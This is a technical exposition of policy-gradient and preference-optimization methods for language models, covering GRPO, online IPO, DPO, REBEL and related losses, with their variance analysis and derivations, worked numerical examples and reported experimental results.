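In the proof, the two-sided estimate is the average of two quantities with equal variance V and covariance C, so its variance is ½(V + C). The condition makes C negative or zero, which is sufficient to reduce the variance but not necessary, because C can't exceed V when the two variances are equal, and so ½(V + C) ≤ V in every case. The condition fails in the example, since 0.42 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × 0.3² = −0.0079. The covariance there is +0.0040, yet the variance still falls from 0.0070 to ½(0.0070 + 0.0040) = 0.0055.

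When the condition holds, the variance falls by at least half. With 0/1 labels and no KL penalty, the condition holds with equality for any policy and any oracle, because f² = ¼ for every pair and the scores of two independent responses have an average inner product of zero. The two-sided variance is then exactly ½(V − ‖g‖²), where g is the true gradient. In the example that is ½(0.0485 − 0.0040) = 0.0223. Using both score functions therefore reduces the variance at least as much as doubling the number of labelled pairs, but it requires backpropagating through both responses instead of one.

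### Comparing every response in a group

Developers often sample more than two responses to each prompt. Take K independent responses y₁, …, y_K, and average the two-sided estimate over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Collecting the terms that contain each score function gives

(1/K) Σᵢ s(yᵢ) (wᵢ − ½),

where wᵢ is the mean probability that yᵢ beats each of the other K − 1 responses. Suppose the sample is a, b, b, b. Response a wins with probability 0.8 against each of the others, so its weight is 0.3. Each b has a mean win probability of (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 0.4 and a weight of −0.1. The estimate is ¼(0.7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.075, which is also the average over six pairs of which three are mixed and contribute 0.15 each.

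If reward differences rᵢ − rⱼ replace p − ½, the weight becomes rᵢ minus the mean reward of the other responses, which is the leave-one-out estimator, usually called RLOO. Under Bradley–Terry, as with single pairs, this update matches the win-rate update up to scale only when reward differences are small. With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, the RLOO weights are −5.5, −4 and 9.5, so RLOO pushes the middle response down almost as hard as the worst one. The win-rate weights are about −0.37, −0.13 and 0.50.

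The match is exact in one common case. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one, and the preference oracle always prefers correct answers to incorrect ones and counts all other pairs as ties. Then p − ½ is half the reward difference, so results about training on checkable problems, such as mathematics with known answers, apply directly to this oracle.

Comparing all pairs uses each response K − 1 times. For the two-response example, the next table compares the resulting variance with the variance from splitting the K responses into K/2 separate pairs. Labels for different pairs are independent.

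| K | Comparisons, all pairs | Variance, probabilities | Variance, labels | Variance, labels, K/2 separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0055 | 0.0223 | 0.0223 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0014 | 0.0042 | 0.0111 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0005 | 0.0011 | 0.0056 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0028 |

With 16 responses, comparing all pairs cuts the variance by a factor of nearly eight but takes 120 labels instead of eight.

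### GRPO as a U-statistic

A U-statistic is the average of a symmetric function over all subsets of a given size. The sample variance is one, since it equals the average of ½(x − x')² over all pairs of observations. Wassily Hoeffding developed the theory in 1948, including a way to split a U-statistic's error into uncorrelated parts.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, apply this theory to GRPO, which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples a group of K responses to each prompt, gives each one a reward, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Their main analysis leaves out the division, the KL penalty and the correction for old samples, and subtracts the mean reward of the other K − 1 responses. Subtracting the full group mean would only multiply the estimate by (K − 1)/K. The resulting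 gradient is a U-statistic, the average of ½(s(y) − s(y'))(r(y) − r(y')) over all pairs of responses in the group. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* uses the same two-sided reward gradient for single pairs.

For any U-statistic built on pairs, Hoeffding's split gives a variance of the form A/K + C/(K(K − 1)). In the worked example it is

0.0030/K + 0.0079/(K(K − 1)).

Zhou and colleagues show that, for rewards, the first term is exactly the variance of an ideal estimator that subtracts the policy's true average reward for the prompt. They call this the oracle estimator, in a different sense from a preference oracle. The second term is the variance added by estimating that average from the group, and it shrinks faster than the first as K grows. The same pattern holds in the example. If the exact win rates 0.71 and 0.41 were known, a single response would give 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147 or 0.3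 × 0.09 = 0.027, with variance 0.0030. Comparing all pairs adds 17.5% to the ideal variance at K = 16 and 4% at K = 64.

They measured the effect on 500 synthetic arithmetic questions with three versions of a half-billion-parameter model. Subtracting no baseline gave the largest error at every group size K from 4 to 64. The group-mean estimator came close to the ideal one at K = 8 and was almost indistinguishable from it at 32 and 64.

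For large groups, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better than the average reward, provided that the squared length of the score function is uncorrelated with the reward. The worked example violates this assumption, because the rarer response a has both the longer score function and the higher win rate. Weighting each win rate by the squared length of its score moves the best baseline from 0.5 to 0.62. With that baseline and known win rates, the gradient estimate has no variance, because it is 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.063 when a is sampled and 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063 when the other response is sampled. The variance disappears completely only because there are two responses, but the example shows that the average reward, though convenient, need not be the best baseline. Whether the assumption holds for language models is an empirical question, and Zhou and colleagues support it mainly by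 citing the success of algorithms that use the average reward.

### The best group size for a fixed budget

If generating responses is the main expense, a developer with a budget of N responses per update can sample many responses to a few prompts or a few responses to many. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give the exact mean squared error with B prompts and K responses to each:

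c₁/B + c₂/(BK) + c₃/(BK(K − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient varies from prompt to prompt, while c₂ and c₃ measure variation between responses to the same prompt. With B = N/K the error becomes

( c₁K + c₂ + c₃/(K − 1) ) / N.

Larger groups raise the first term and lower the last. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size,

K* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁),

which does not depend on the budget N.

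Gong and colleagues estimated c₃/c₁ partway through training on five tasks, using only the last four layers of each model to save computation. The formula turns their ratios into these group sizes:

| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best group size |
|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7 | 4 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6 |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 |
| DAPO-Math-17k (harder mathematics) | 507 | 24 |

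They also found that c₂ and c₃ are about equal, which makes it possible to compare group sizes, and the better size depends on the task. For the same number of responses, groups of two have about 1.7 times the error of groups of 16 on GSM8K, but groups of 16 have about 1.5 times the error of groups of two on base conversion.

Training results fit the theory loosely. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 responses per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. A group size of 32 gave the best test accuracy at every checkpoint except the first, but most of the differences were not statistically significant over five runs. One would expect this from the formula, since with the GSM8K ratios the error at K = 32 is less than 2% above the minimum at K = 18. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset, the best size was 64 with budgets of 1,024 and 2,048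 and 128 with a budget of 4,096, although in theory it should not depend on the budget. Each of these settings was run only once, and all the accuracies were between 74.9% and 78.2%.

Gong and colleagues then estimate the ratio during training and adjust the group size as it changes. Because c₁ is small, a slight underestimate can lead to an enormous group, so their method adds a penalty for this uncertainty. On ten mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.1%, against 44.5% for the best fixed size. This gain is hard to interpret, because the fixed sizes 16, 32 and 64 scored 44.2%, 41.4% and 44.5%, which looks more like variation between runs than an effect of group size. The evidence from smaller models is firmer, since the adaptive method generally did better over five random seeds. Across their experiments, the adjustment added 7% to 10% to training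 time.

### Groups of two

A group of two is the smallest that allows any comparison, and developers have usually considered it too small to estimate an average. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO works mainly by contrasting good responses with bad ones, so that pairs should be enough. With 0/1 rewards, and m correct and n incorrect responses in a group of K, the GRPO gradient is

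(√(mn)/K) ( s̄₊ − s̄₋ ),

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average score functions of the correct and incorrect responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives this formula and reads it as a positively weighted average over correct–incorrect pairs, built from the same differences of score functions as the DPO gradient. The weights differ, however, so the two methods do not generally take the same step. With K = 2 the formula gives ½(s₊ − s₋) when one response is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. That is twice the two-sided estimator for an oracle that prefers correct answers.

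Wu, Ma and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on one or two sets of mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks, with 32 answers to each question. Training with groups of two used 0.15 million responses instead of 1.2 million, took 21% of the time, and kept 98.1% of the average performance.

That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of training with smaller groups, because it includes what the models could already do before training. Mean accuracy was lower with groups of two in 19 of the 25 comparisons, typically by one or two percentage points. For the DS-1.5B model, the average over the five benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 42.2% with groups of two and to 43.8% with groups of 16, so the smaller groups achieved about 85% of the gain with an eighth of the responses.

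The result is more convincing than its explanation. Wu, Ma and colleagues describe the incorrect response as a control variate, a correlated quantity that cancels shared noise when subtracted. This requires the score functions of the correct and incorrect responses to be positively correlated, which they expect because the responses come from the same model and prompt. But the model samples the two responses independently, so their score functions are uncorrelated for a given prompt. Any correlation must come from differences between prompts. The symmetry argument for two-sided estimates does not require this correlation.

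Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, changing the group size also changes what it optimises. Let q be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. Wu, Ma and colleagues show that in very large groups the average weight of a response is its reward minus q, divided by √(q(1 − q)), whereas in groups of two the average weight has no such divisor. Large groups therefore give extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. Their experiments compare two objectives as well as two levels of noise, and do not establish which weighting is better.

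One practical objection to pairs is that they are rarely mixed, with one right and one wrong answer, when questions are hard. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, against 56% of groups of 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends groups of two for success rates between 30% and 70%, and larger groups for hard problems. Wu, Ma and colleagues reply that eight pairs spread over training contain as many attempts as one group of 16, and that later attempts benefit from an improved policy. Even without improvement, the chance that at least one of eight pairs is mixed is about 55%. But this argument assumes equal numbers of responses, and their main runs gave groups of two only an eighth as many as groups of 16.

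Pairs are also wasted when the policy is so strong that both answers are usually right. In a longer run on MATH, Wu, Ma and colleagues replaced such pairs with new samples, and groups of two then did better than groups of 16 and took less time.

### From rewards to pairwise preferences

All of these GRPO results assume that each response has its own reward, and *It Takes Two* assumes that the reward is 0 or 1. Much of the variance theory doesn't need individual rewards. Hoeffding's split requires only a symmetric function of two responses, and (s(y) − s(y'))(p(y ≻ y') − ½) is symmetric because both factors change sign when the responses swap places. The three-term error formula and the expression for K* therefore hold for any pairwise oracle, including one with cyclic preferences, although c₁, c₂ and c₃ take different values. Fewer pairs are wasted if the oracle can rank two correct answers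 by quality, because those pairs still give a signal.

The equivalence with an ideal baseline does not hold in general. With rewards, an error in the group mean shifts every weight by the same amount, and the score functions it multiplies average to zero. With preferences, an unrepresentative sample can raise one response's weight and lower another's. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, C always beats A, and the policy chooses each a third of the time. Every response then has a true win rate of ½, so an estimator using the true win rates would always return exactly zero. The all-pairs estimator has a variance of about 0.056/K in large groups, summed over the three logits, because too many copies of A in a group raise C's estimated win rate and lower B's.

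If the labels for different pairs are independent, label noise increases only c₃. In the worked example, it raises the numerator of the second variance term from 0.0079 to 0.0415. This noise favours larger groups as long as generating responses takes most of the compute. That is the case with a reward model, which scores K responses in K evaluations and gives every pairwise comparison without further evaluations.

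A judge that has to read two responses together needs K(K − 1)/2 queries per prompt. If those queries are the main cost and M of them are available, then B = 2M/(K(K − 1)), and the error becomes

( c₁K(K − 1) + c₂(K − 1) + c₃ ) / (2M).

Every term that depends on the group size K increases with K, so groups of two are best regardless of the constants. When human labelers charge per comparison, the cheapest way to reduce the error is to show them pairs from new prompts.

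## Squared contrastive losses with the same gradient

The two-sided estimators can be written as gradients of a loss, which is what training software is built to minimise. If the pairs come from the current policy and the program holds the sampling distribution constant while differentiating, the expected gradient of the IPO loss is a negative multiple of the policy gradient for win rate with a KL penalty. A squared loss on reward differences has the same relation to expected reward with a KL penalty.

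The claim concerns only the gradients at the current parameters. The loss and the objective are different functions, and their gradients can differ if any of these conditions fails.

### The proof for online IPO

Let y and y' come independently from a frozen copy of the policy. Write p for p(y ≻ y'), h for the log-ratio margin h(y, y') and s for the score function. Averaging the IPO loss over the two possible labels gives

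p (h − 1/(2β))² + (1 − p) (−h − 1/(2β))² = h² − (2/β)(p − ½) h + 1/(4β²).

The last term is constant. The middle term carries the preferences and h² carries the KL penalty, so the proof can treat them separately.

For the preference part, ∇h = s(y) − s(y'), and the expected gradient is

−(2/β) E[ (p − ½)(s(y) − s(y')) ].

Swapping y and y' changes the sign of p − ½, so the two score functions contribute equally. Each contributes E[(p − ½) s(y)], which is the gradient of the win rate W against the frozen copy. The total gradient of the loss is −(4/β)∇W.

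For the KL part, write u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = u(y) − u(y'). The expected gradient of h² is

2 E[ (u(y) − u(y'))(s(y) − s(y')) ] = 4 E[ u(y) s(y) ] = 4 ∇KL.

Cross terms such as E[u(y') s(y)] vanish because the responses are independent and the score function has mean zero under π. Adding the two parts gives

−(4/β) ∇( W − β KL ).

This is Proposition 4.2 of Calandriello and colleagues, who call the method online IPO. They also interpret its stationary point as the equilibrium of a game, an interpretation covered in the discussion of cyclic preferences.

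The relation also holds for individual pairs. The gradient of the averaged loss on any pair is −4/β times ½(s(y) − s(y'))(p − ½ − βh), the two-sided estimator with its KL term. With a single label, z replaces p on both sides. Online IPO therefore has the same variance as the two-sided estimator, apart from the scale.

### The constant in front

Calandriello and colleagues give the constant as 2/β, but it is 4/β for the loss they train with, which includes both labels. Their proof weights the loss for "y beats y'" by p(y ≻ y') and leaves out the loss for the opposite label, which contributes the same amount on average.

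In the two-response example, with π = π_ref and β = 0.1, a mixed pair has a loss gradient of −6 with respect to z_a. Mixed pairs make up 42% of the sample, so the mean gradient is −2.52, which is −40 times the true gradient of 0.063. Counting only one label gives −1.26.

Because of the factor 1/β, a smaller penalty also makes the step larger under plain gradient descent. Calandriello and colleagues avoid this in their code by minimising βh² − h for a labelled pair, which is the IPO loss multiplied by β, with the constant dropped. The multiple is then −4 for every β, while for the variant (βh − ½)² it is −4β. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, cancel most of these differences.

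In a summarisation experiment with a 770-million-parameter model, online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG, a one-sided method, in 62% of comparisons. Lower variance is one possible reason. But the methods also differed in learning rate and best penalty weight (1.0 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG), and Nash-MD-PG drew its opponent from a mixture of the policy and π_ref, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from using both score functions.

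### The same result for rewards

Now replace the preference with a reward difference Δ = r(y) − r(y') and minimise

E[ (βh − Δ)² ].

The gradient for each pair is −2β(Δ − βh)(s(y) − s(y')), which is −4β times the two-sided reward estimator. On fresh pairs, the Δ term averages to −4β∇E[r], by the same swap of y and y', and the h term again gives the KL gradient, scaled by 4β². The mean gradient is therefore −4β∇J, where J is expected reward minus β times the KL.

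IPO is the same regression with a different target. Completing the square in its averaged loss gives (βh − (p − ½))², up to an additive constant and a factor of β². With a single label in place of p, the target is ½ or −½.

The choice between the two targets matters a great deal off-policy, because a sufficiently flexible policy can fit reward differences exactly on every pair but usually can't do the same for preferences. A reward difference and βh are both differences between one number for each response, and the only policy that makes them equal on every pair is π*, the best policy for reward under the KL penalty. Preferences usually don't split in this way, even under Bradley–Terry. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A beats B with probability 0.73, and B beats C with the same probability. An exact fit would need A to beat C with probability 0.96, but Bradley–Terry gives 0.88.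 The policy with the lowest loss then depends on how often each pair appears.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient, RPO and REBEL

Three published methods use the reward regression in different forms.

*Contrastive Policy Gradient* (CoPG; Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) maximises Δh − (β/2)h² for each pair. The coefficient of h² is β/2 because differentiating h² gives a factor of 2. The objective equals −(βh − Δ)²/(2β) plus a term independent of the policy. On fresh pairs the gradient averages to 2∇J, and for each pair it is the RLOO estimate with two responses, up to scale. Setting Δ to ½ for the labelled winner recovers IPO. CoPG needs neither a value network nor the probabilities of the policy that generated the pairs.

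*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a more general loss, RPO, which measures the distance between βh and ηΔ. Here η rescales the reward, and the choice of distance determines the algorithm. For K responses, one option is to subtract from each log-ratio and each reward the mean over the other K − 1 responses, then sum the squared discrepancies. With η = 1, the gradient is the RLOO estimate with a KL penalty, multiplied by −βK²/(K − 1). For K = 2, this factor is again −4β.

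The squared distance is essential here. RPO also allows a distance between two softmax distributions, one computed from the rewards and one from the policy's log-ratios. An exact fit still gives π*, but the gradient now weights each score function by a difference of softmax probabilities, so it is no longer the policy gradient.

REBEL, by Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, works in rounds. In round t it samples pairs from the current policy π_t, though the second response may come from a dataset instead, and then fits a new policy by minimising

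( β( log[π(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π(y')/π_t(y')] ) − Δ )².

The reference is therefore the policy from the start of the round, not the original model. An exact solution is π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β is 1/η in the paper's notation. This is a mirror descent step, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding to parameters.

At the start of each round the margin is zero, so the first gradient step is the ordinary policy gradient for reward. The KL penalty appears only once the policy has moved within the round. Gao and colleagues also show that linearising the margins and solving the least-squares problem exactly gives the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the distribution over responses changes.

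If the oracle supplies preferences but not rewards, y and y' can each be compared with a third response y'' sampled from π_t. The target becomes 2p(y ≻ y'') − 2p(y' ≻ y''), whose mean over y'' is twice the difference in win rate between y and y'.

| Method | Target of the regression | Regularises towards |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | p(y ≻ y') − ½, or ±½ for a label | π_ref |
| CoPG | r(y) − r(y') | π_ref |
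| RPO, squared distance | η(r(y) − r(y')) | π_ref |
| REBEL | r(y) − r(y') | π_t, the policy at the start of the round |

On Reddit summarisation with 2.8-billion-parameter models, Gao and colleagues report these win rates against human-written summaries: 70.2% for REBEL, 67.4% for PPO and 63.1% for DPO on freshly generated pairs. REBEL also ended slightly further from the initial model than PPO (a KL of 29.0 versus 27.2), which may explain part of its lead.

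Using the size of the reward gap, not just its sign, seems to help somewhat. When one round of REBEL and a run of DPO trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, REBEL had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for response length (48.3% to 44.9%), but the uncorrected rates were almost equal (41.8% and 41.6%).

### REBEL's moving reference

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, object that the moving reference makes the reward tilt compound. If every round is solved exactly, then after K rounds

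π_K(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(K r(y)/β).

After K rounds, the effective penalty weight is β/K, which approaches zero as K grows. Ten rounds with β = 1 tilt the policy toward high-reward responses as much as the optimum for β = 0.1 does. In the limit, the policy always gives the highest-reward response.

Kim and colleagues grant that this maximises expected reward, but they object that the policy no longer approximates π* and loses the variety and graded preferences that π* would keep. Whether that is a defect depends on the aim. REBEL's KL term limits how far the policy moves in one round, but nothing in the method keeps the policy close to the original model over many rounds. When the reward model is imperfect, though, keeping the policy close to the original model is usually the reason for having a penalty.

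They propose two repairs. One puts π_ref back in place of π_t, as in CoPG. The other keeps π_t but subtracts β_c log[π_t(y)/π_ref(y)] from the reward, so that each round learns only the part of the reward that the policy has not yet absorbed. If β_c = β, the terms in π_t cancel from the squared loss and the repairs are identical. Otherwise, an exactly solved round changes the log-ratio u to

(1 − β_c/β) u + r/β,

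up to a constant. Repeating this leads to u = r/β_c whenever β_c lies between 0 and 2β. The calibration weight β_c thus determines the final policy, and β determines only how quickly training approaches it.

Kim and colleagues call the general scheme on-policy reward distillation. Each round samples pairs from the latest policy, applies either repair, and minimises any loss that is zero only when the policy's scaled margin equals the reward difference.

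They compared REBEL with the calibrated version over five rounds, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. REBEL's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 40.8% to 43.8% by the third round and then fell to 42.9%. The calibrated version's rate rose from 39.0% to 44.1% without falling along the way. The pattern matches the prediction, but a drop of 0.9 points on a benchmark of 805 prompts is weak evidence.

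The penalty weights weaken it further. REBEL used 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² in the rest. Exact solutions would have put about 99% of the total tilt into the first round and collapsed the policy immediately. The policy did not collapse, so the regressions must have stopped far short of their exact solutions, and the compounding formula describes a limit that these runs never approached. Gao and colleagues also saw a decline, from 34.5 to 30.0 over three rounds on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and suspected overfitting to the training prompts.

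### Pairs from an older policy

Suppose the pairs come from some other distribution μ, such as an earlier policy. The relation for individual pairs still holds, because it follows from algebra alone. But the step from individual pairs to the policy gradient fails, because it requires the score function to average to zero, which is true under π but generally not under μ.

If A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the policy and the reference are both uniform, the two-sided estimate for the three logits averages (0.33, 0, −0.33) on fresh pairs. If μ instead produces C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, the average is (0.17, 0.07, −0.24). The first step then makes B more likely, because B is mostly compared with C, which has a lower reward. But with β = 1 the best policy is (0.67, 0.24, 0.09), in which B is less likely than at the start.

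Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that π* is still the only solution for any sampling distribution with the same support as π_ref, even if the two responses come from different distributions. The choice of distribution changes only the path training takes to that solution.

This depends on the policy being able to represent π*. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the two gradients when the sampling distribution μ is also the reference. They differ by a factor of π(y)/μ(y) on each sample. Maximising the regularised reward minimises KL(π ‖ π*), whereas the regression minimises the average of log²(π/π*) under μ. If the policy cannot match π* exactly, the two objectives can lead to different policies.

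*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) derives an off-policy gradient whose baseline is the average regularised reward under the sampling distribution. Subtracting this baseline only reduces variance on fresh samples, but on old samples the correct solution depends on it. The squared loss includes the baseline automatically, through the second response.

The ordinary policy gradient can diverge when applied to old samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) considers rewards of 1 and −1 without a KL penalty. The update then maximises the log-probability of good samples minus that of bad ones. This objective has no upper limit because the probability of a bad sample can always shrink further. With on-policy sampling, a bad response would soon stop appearing in the data. With old samples, subtracting a positive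 baseline adds an incentive to move away from the sampling distribution. Under the squared loss, the margin can't grow without limit because the weight Δ − βh changes sign once the margin overshoots its target.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues compared CoPG with the ordinary policy gradient on a problem with three actions, whose rewards were 2.5, 2 and 1. They used β = 0.5, a uniform reference policy and 10,000 pairs that mostly contained the worst action. CoPG found the best policy. The ordinary policy gradient made the initial policy worse without a baseline, and converged to a suboptimal policy when the baseline was the policy's exact average reward.

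IPO also converged to a policy other than the best one for reward, but for another reason. The best policy for reward chooses the top action 71% of the time, whereas IPO's solution for these data chooses it 42% of the time. Most of that gap comes from scale, because p − ½ can't exceed ½, so the same β keeps IPO closer to the reference. Lowering IPO's β to about 0.11 would raise the 42% to 68%.

The rest of the gap arises because IPO's solution really does depend on where the pairs come from. With pairs from a fixed μ, the solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/β), where p(y ≻ μ) is the probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ. For A, B and C with Bradley–Terry preferences, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the solution favours A over B by 7.7 to 1 if μ is uniform, but by 5.3 to 1 if μ mostly produces C. If the developer keeps replacing μ with recent policies, μ matches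 the current policy at any point where the policy stops changing, so online IPO's stationary point remains a stationary point.

Calandriello and colleagues study IPO-MD, which deliberately departs from on-policy sampling by drawing both responses from a mixture proportional to π^(1−α) π_ref^α. They show that it has the same stationary point as a one-sided method that draws only the opponent from the mixture, although the gradients differ. Their formula for the IPO-MD gradient should keep the average log-ratio as a baseline. They drop it on the grounds that the score function of π has mean zero under the mixture, but this ignores the mixture's normalising constant, which changes with the parameters. With π(a) = 0.3, a uniform reference and α = ½, the z_a component of the score has mean about 0.10. The correction doesn't affect the result about stationary points, which follows from the formula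 for IPO's solution.

The correction weights that Wu and colleagues use restore the policy gradient exactly, at the price of high variance when μ is old.

### Several updates per batch

The first update on a fresh batch follows the policy gradient. By the second update, the policy has moved and the pairs are off-policy, so everything above applies, where μ is the policy at the start of the batch.

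The discrepancy is small for small steps. A developer might instead minimise the loss completely on a very large batch before sampling again. One such batch would be enough to reach π* with rewards and a fixed reference. With preferences, it only gives the best policy against the previous one, so the developer has to repeat the process. Any policy this procedure leaves unchanged is also a stationary point of online IPO, although such large steps can overshoot it.

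Real batches contain a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and their labels are noisy. If the oracle prefers y with probability 0.8 and β = 0.1, the target margin in the two-response example is 3, but a single label gives a target of 5 or −5. Taking one small step per label averages out this noise over many batches, whereas repeated steps on the same labelled pair pull its margin towards 5 or −5, depending on the label. Reusing reward differences from a fixed reward model is safer because they do not have this noise.

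### Differentiating through the sampler

Unfreezing the sampler lets training also reduce the loss by generating pairs on which the loss is low. The expected gradient gains the term E[(s(y) + s(y')) × loss], so it no longer matches the policy gradient.

With rewards, π* still has zero loss, but it is no longer the only solution. A policy that always gives the same response produces only pairs of identical responses, for which the margin and the reward difference are both zero. The loss falls to zero as the policy approaches this state, even if the response it repeats is the worst available.

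With preferences, the distortion goes in the opposite direction. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.8, the reference is uniform and β = 0.1. Online IPO with a frozen sampler stops at a margin of 3, where π(a) is 95%. At that margin, the averaged loss is 16 on a mixed pair and 25 on an identical pair, because the label on two identical responses is random and no margin can predict it. With an unfrozen sampler, the policy can therefore also lower the loss by producing b more often, which makes mixed pairs more common. The loss is then lowest when π(a) is only about 78%.

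## The DPO loss on freshly sampled pairs

Online DPO uses the same training loop as online IPO. It also holds the sampled pairs fixed during each update, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes. Its gradient contains the same two score functions but with different weights. This gradient matches the win-rate gradient exactly only at π = π_ref, and the reward gradient only approximately.

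### The oracle's probability minus the policy's

Averaged over the two possible labels, the DPO loss for a pair is

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh),

where p is p(y ≻ y') and h is the log-ratio margin. The derivative of log σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), so the derivative of the loss with respect to h is

−β[ p(1 − σ(βh)) − (1 − p)σ(βh) ] = −β( p − σ(βh) ).

Since ∇h = s(y) − s(y'), gradient descent moves the parameters along

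β ( p − σ(βh) ) ( s(y) − s(y') ).

In DPO's derivation, β log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward, so σ(βh) is the preference probability that the policy implies. The weight is the oracle's probability p minus the implied probability. If the oracle prefers y with probability 0.8 and the policy implies 0.6, the update favours y with weight 0.2. If the policy implies 0.9, the weight is −0.1 and the update reduces the margin. As before, a 0/1 label can replace p.

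Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, write the same loss as a KL divergence between two coin flips, one with the oracle's probability and one with the policy's, plus the entropy of the oracle's answer. The entropy measures how unpredictable the label is and does not depend on the policy's margin.

### The win-rate gradient at the reference

When π = π_ref, every margin is zero and every implied probability is ½, so the direction is β(p − ½)(s(y) − s(y')), which is 2β times the two-sided win-rate estimator. In the earlier two-response example (π(a) = 0.3, p(a ≻ b) = 0.8), a mixed pair contributes 0.3β to the z_a component. Mixed pairs occur with probability 0.42, so the mean is 0.42 × 0.3β = 0.126β, which is 2β times the win-rate estimator's mean of 0.063.

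A smaller β therefore weakens the penalty and also shrinks the step. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) finds the same factor of β in the gradients of most DPO variants. Under the IPO loss, a smaller β enlarges the step. With β = 0.1, the first step is 0.0126 for online DPO and 2.52 for online IPO, so under plain gradient descent a learning rate tuned for one will not work for the other.

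Once the policy starts to move, σ(βh) is about ½ + βh/4, and the weight becomes

p − ½ − (β/4)h.

This weight is the same as online IPO's, except that the penalty is a quarter as large. So near the reference, online DPO still follows a win-rate gradient with a KL penalty, but the penalty is much weaker than one would expect from the value of β.

### The reward gradient for small gaps

If preferences follow Bradley–Terry with reward difference Δ, the weight is σ(Δ) − σ(βh). The slope of σ at zero is ¼, so when Δ and βh are both small the weight is about (Δ − βh)/4, and the average direction is

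(β/2) ∇J,

where J is again the KL-regularised reward. In the two-response example Δ is log 4, and the formula gives 0.146β instead of the true 0.126β.

For large gaps, the approximation can have the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. Suppose three responses have rewards 10, 1 and 0, and the policy still equals the reference. The last two columns give the change in each logit.

| Response | Reward | Probability | (β/2)∇J | Online DPO |
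|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.10 | 0.428β | 0.090β |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | −0.101β | 0.049β |
| C | 0 | 0.45 | −0.326β | −0.139β |

The reward gradient lowers B's probability because B's reward is below the policy's average of 1.45. Online DPO raises it, because B usually beats C and losing to A can count against B by at most ½, however much higher A's reward is. With β = 1, the best policy gives B less than 0.1% of the probability, so training has to reverse this increase later.

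*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee linking a lower loss to a higher expected reward, and sampling fresh pairs does not provide one. Suppose A's reward is 200 and the probabilities are 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. B's logit rises almost three times as fast as A's, so A becomes less likely and the first small step lowers the expected reward. Reward gaps this large are unrealistic, but the problem arises because the preference probability is bounded, and it affects any method that follows the win rate.

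### Other convex losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (GPO), group DPO and IPO into one family. They treat the choice of winner as binary classification and apply a loss function f to βh(y_w, y_l), where each f gives a different algorithm. Their main requirement is f'(0) < 0, so that the loss falls when the policy starts to favour the winner.

On fresh pairs, averaging over the two labels gives the descent direction

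−β [ p f'(βh) − (1 − p) f'(−βh) ] ( s(y) − s(y') ).

At π = π_ref the bracket is f'(0)(2p − 1), so the mean direction is −4β f'(0) times the win-rate gradient. Training therefore starts in the same direction for every loss in the family. Expanding to first order in h adds a KL term whose weight relative to the win rate is β f''(0)/(2|f'(0)|).

| Loss | f(x), with x = βh | First step ÷ win-rate gradient | KL weight near π_ref |
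|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−x)) | 2β | β/4 |
| Squared (IPO) | (x − 1)² | 8β | β/2 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − x) | 4β | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | 4β | β/2 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − x)² | 8β | β/2 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^x)² | β | β/4 |

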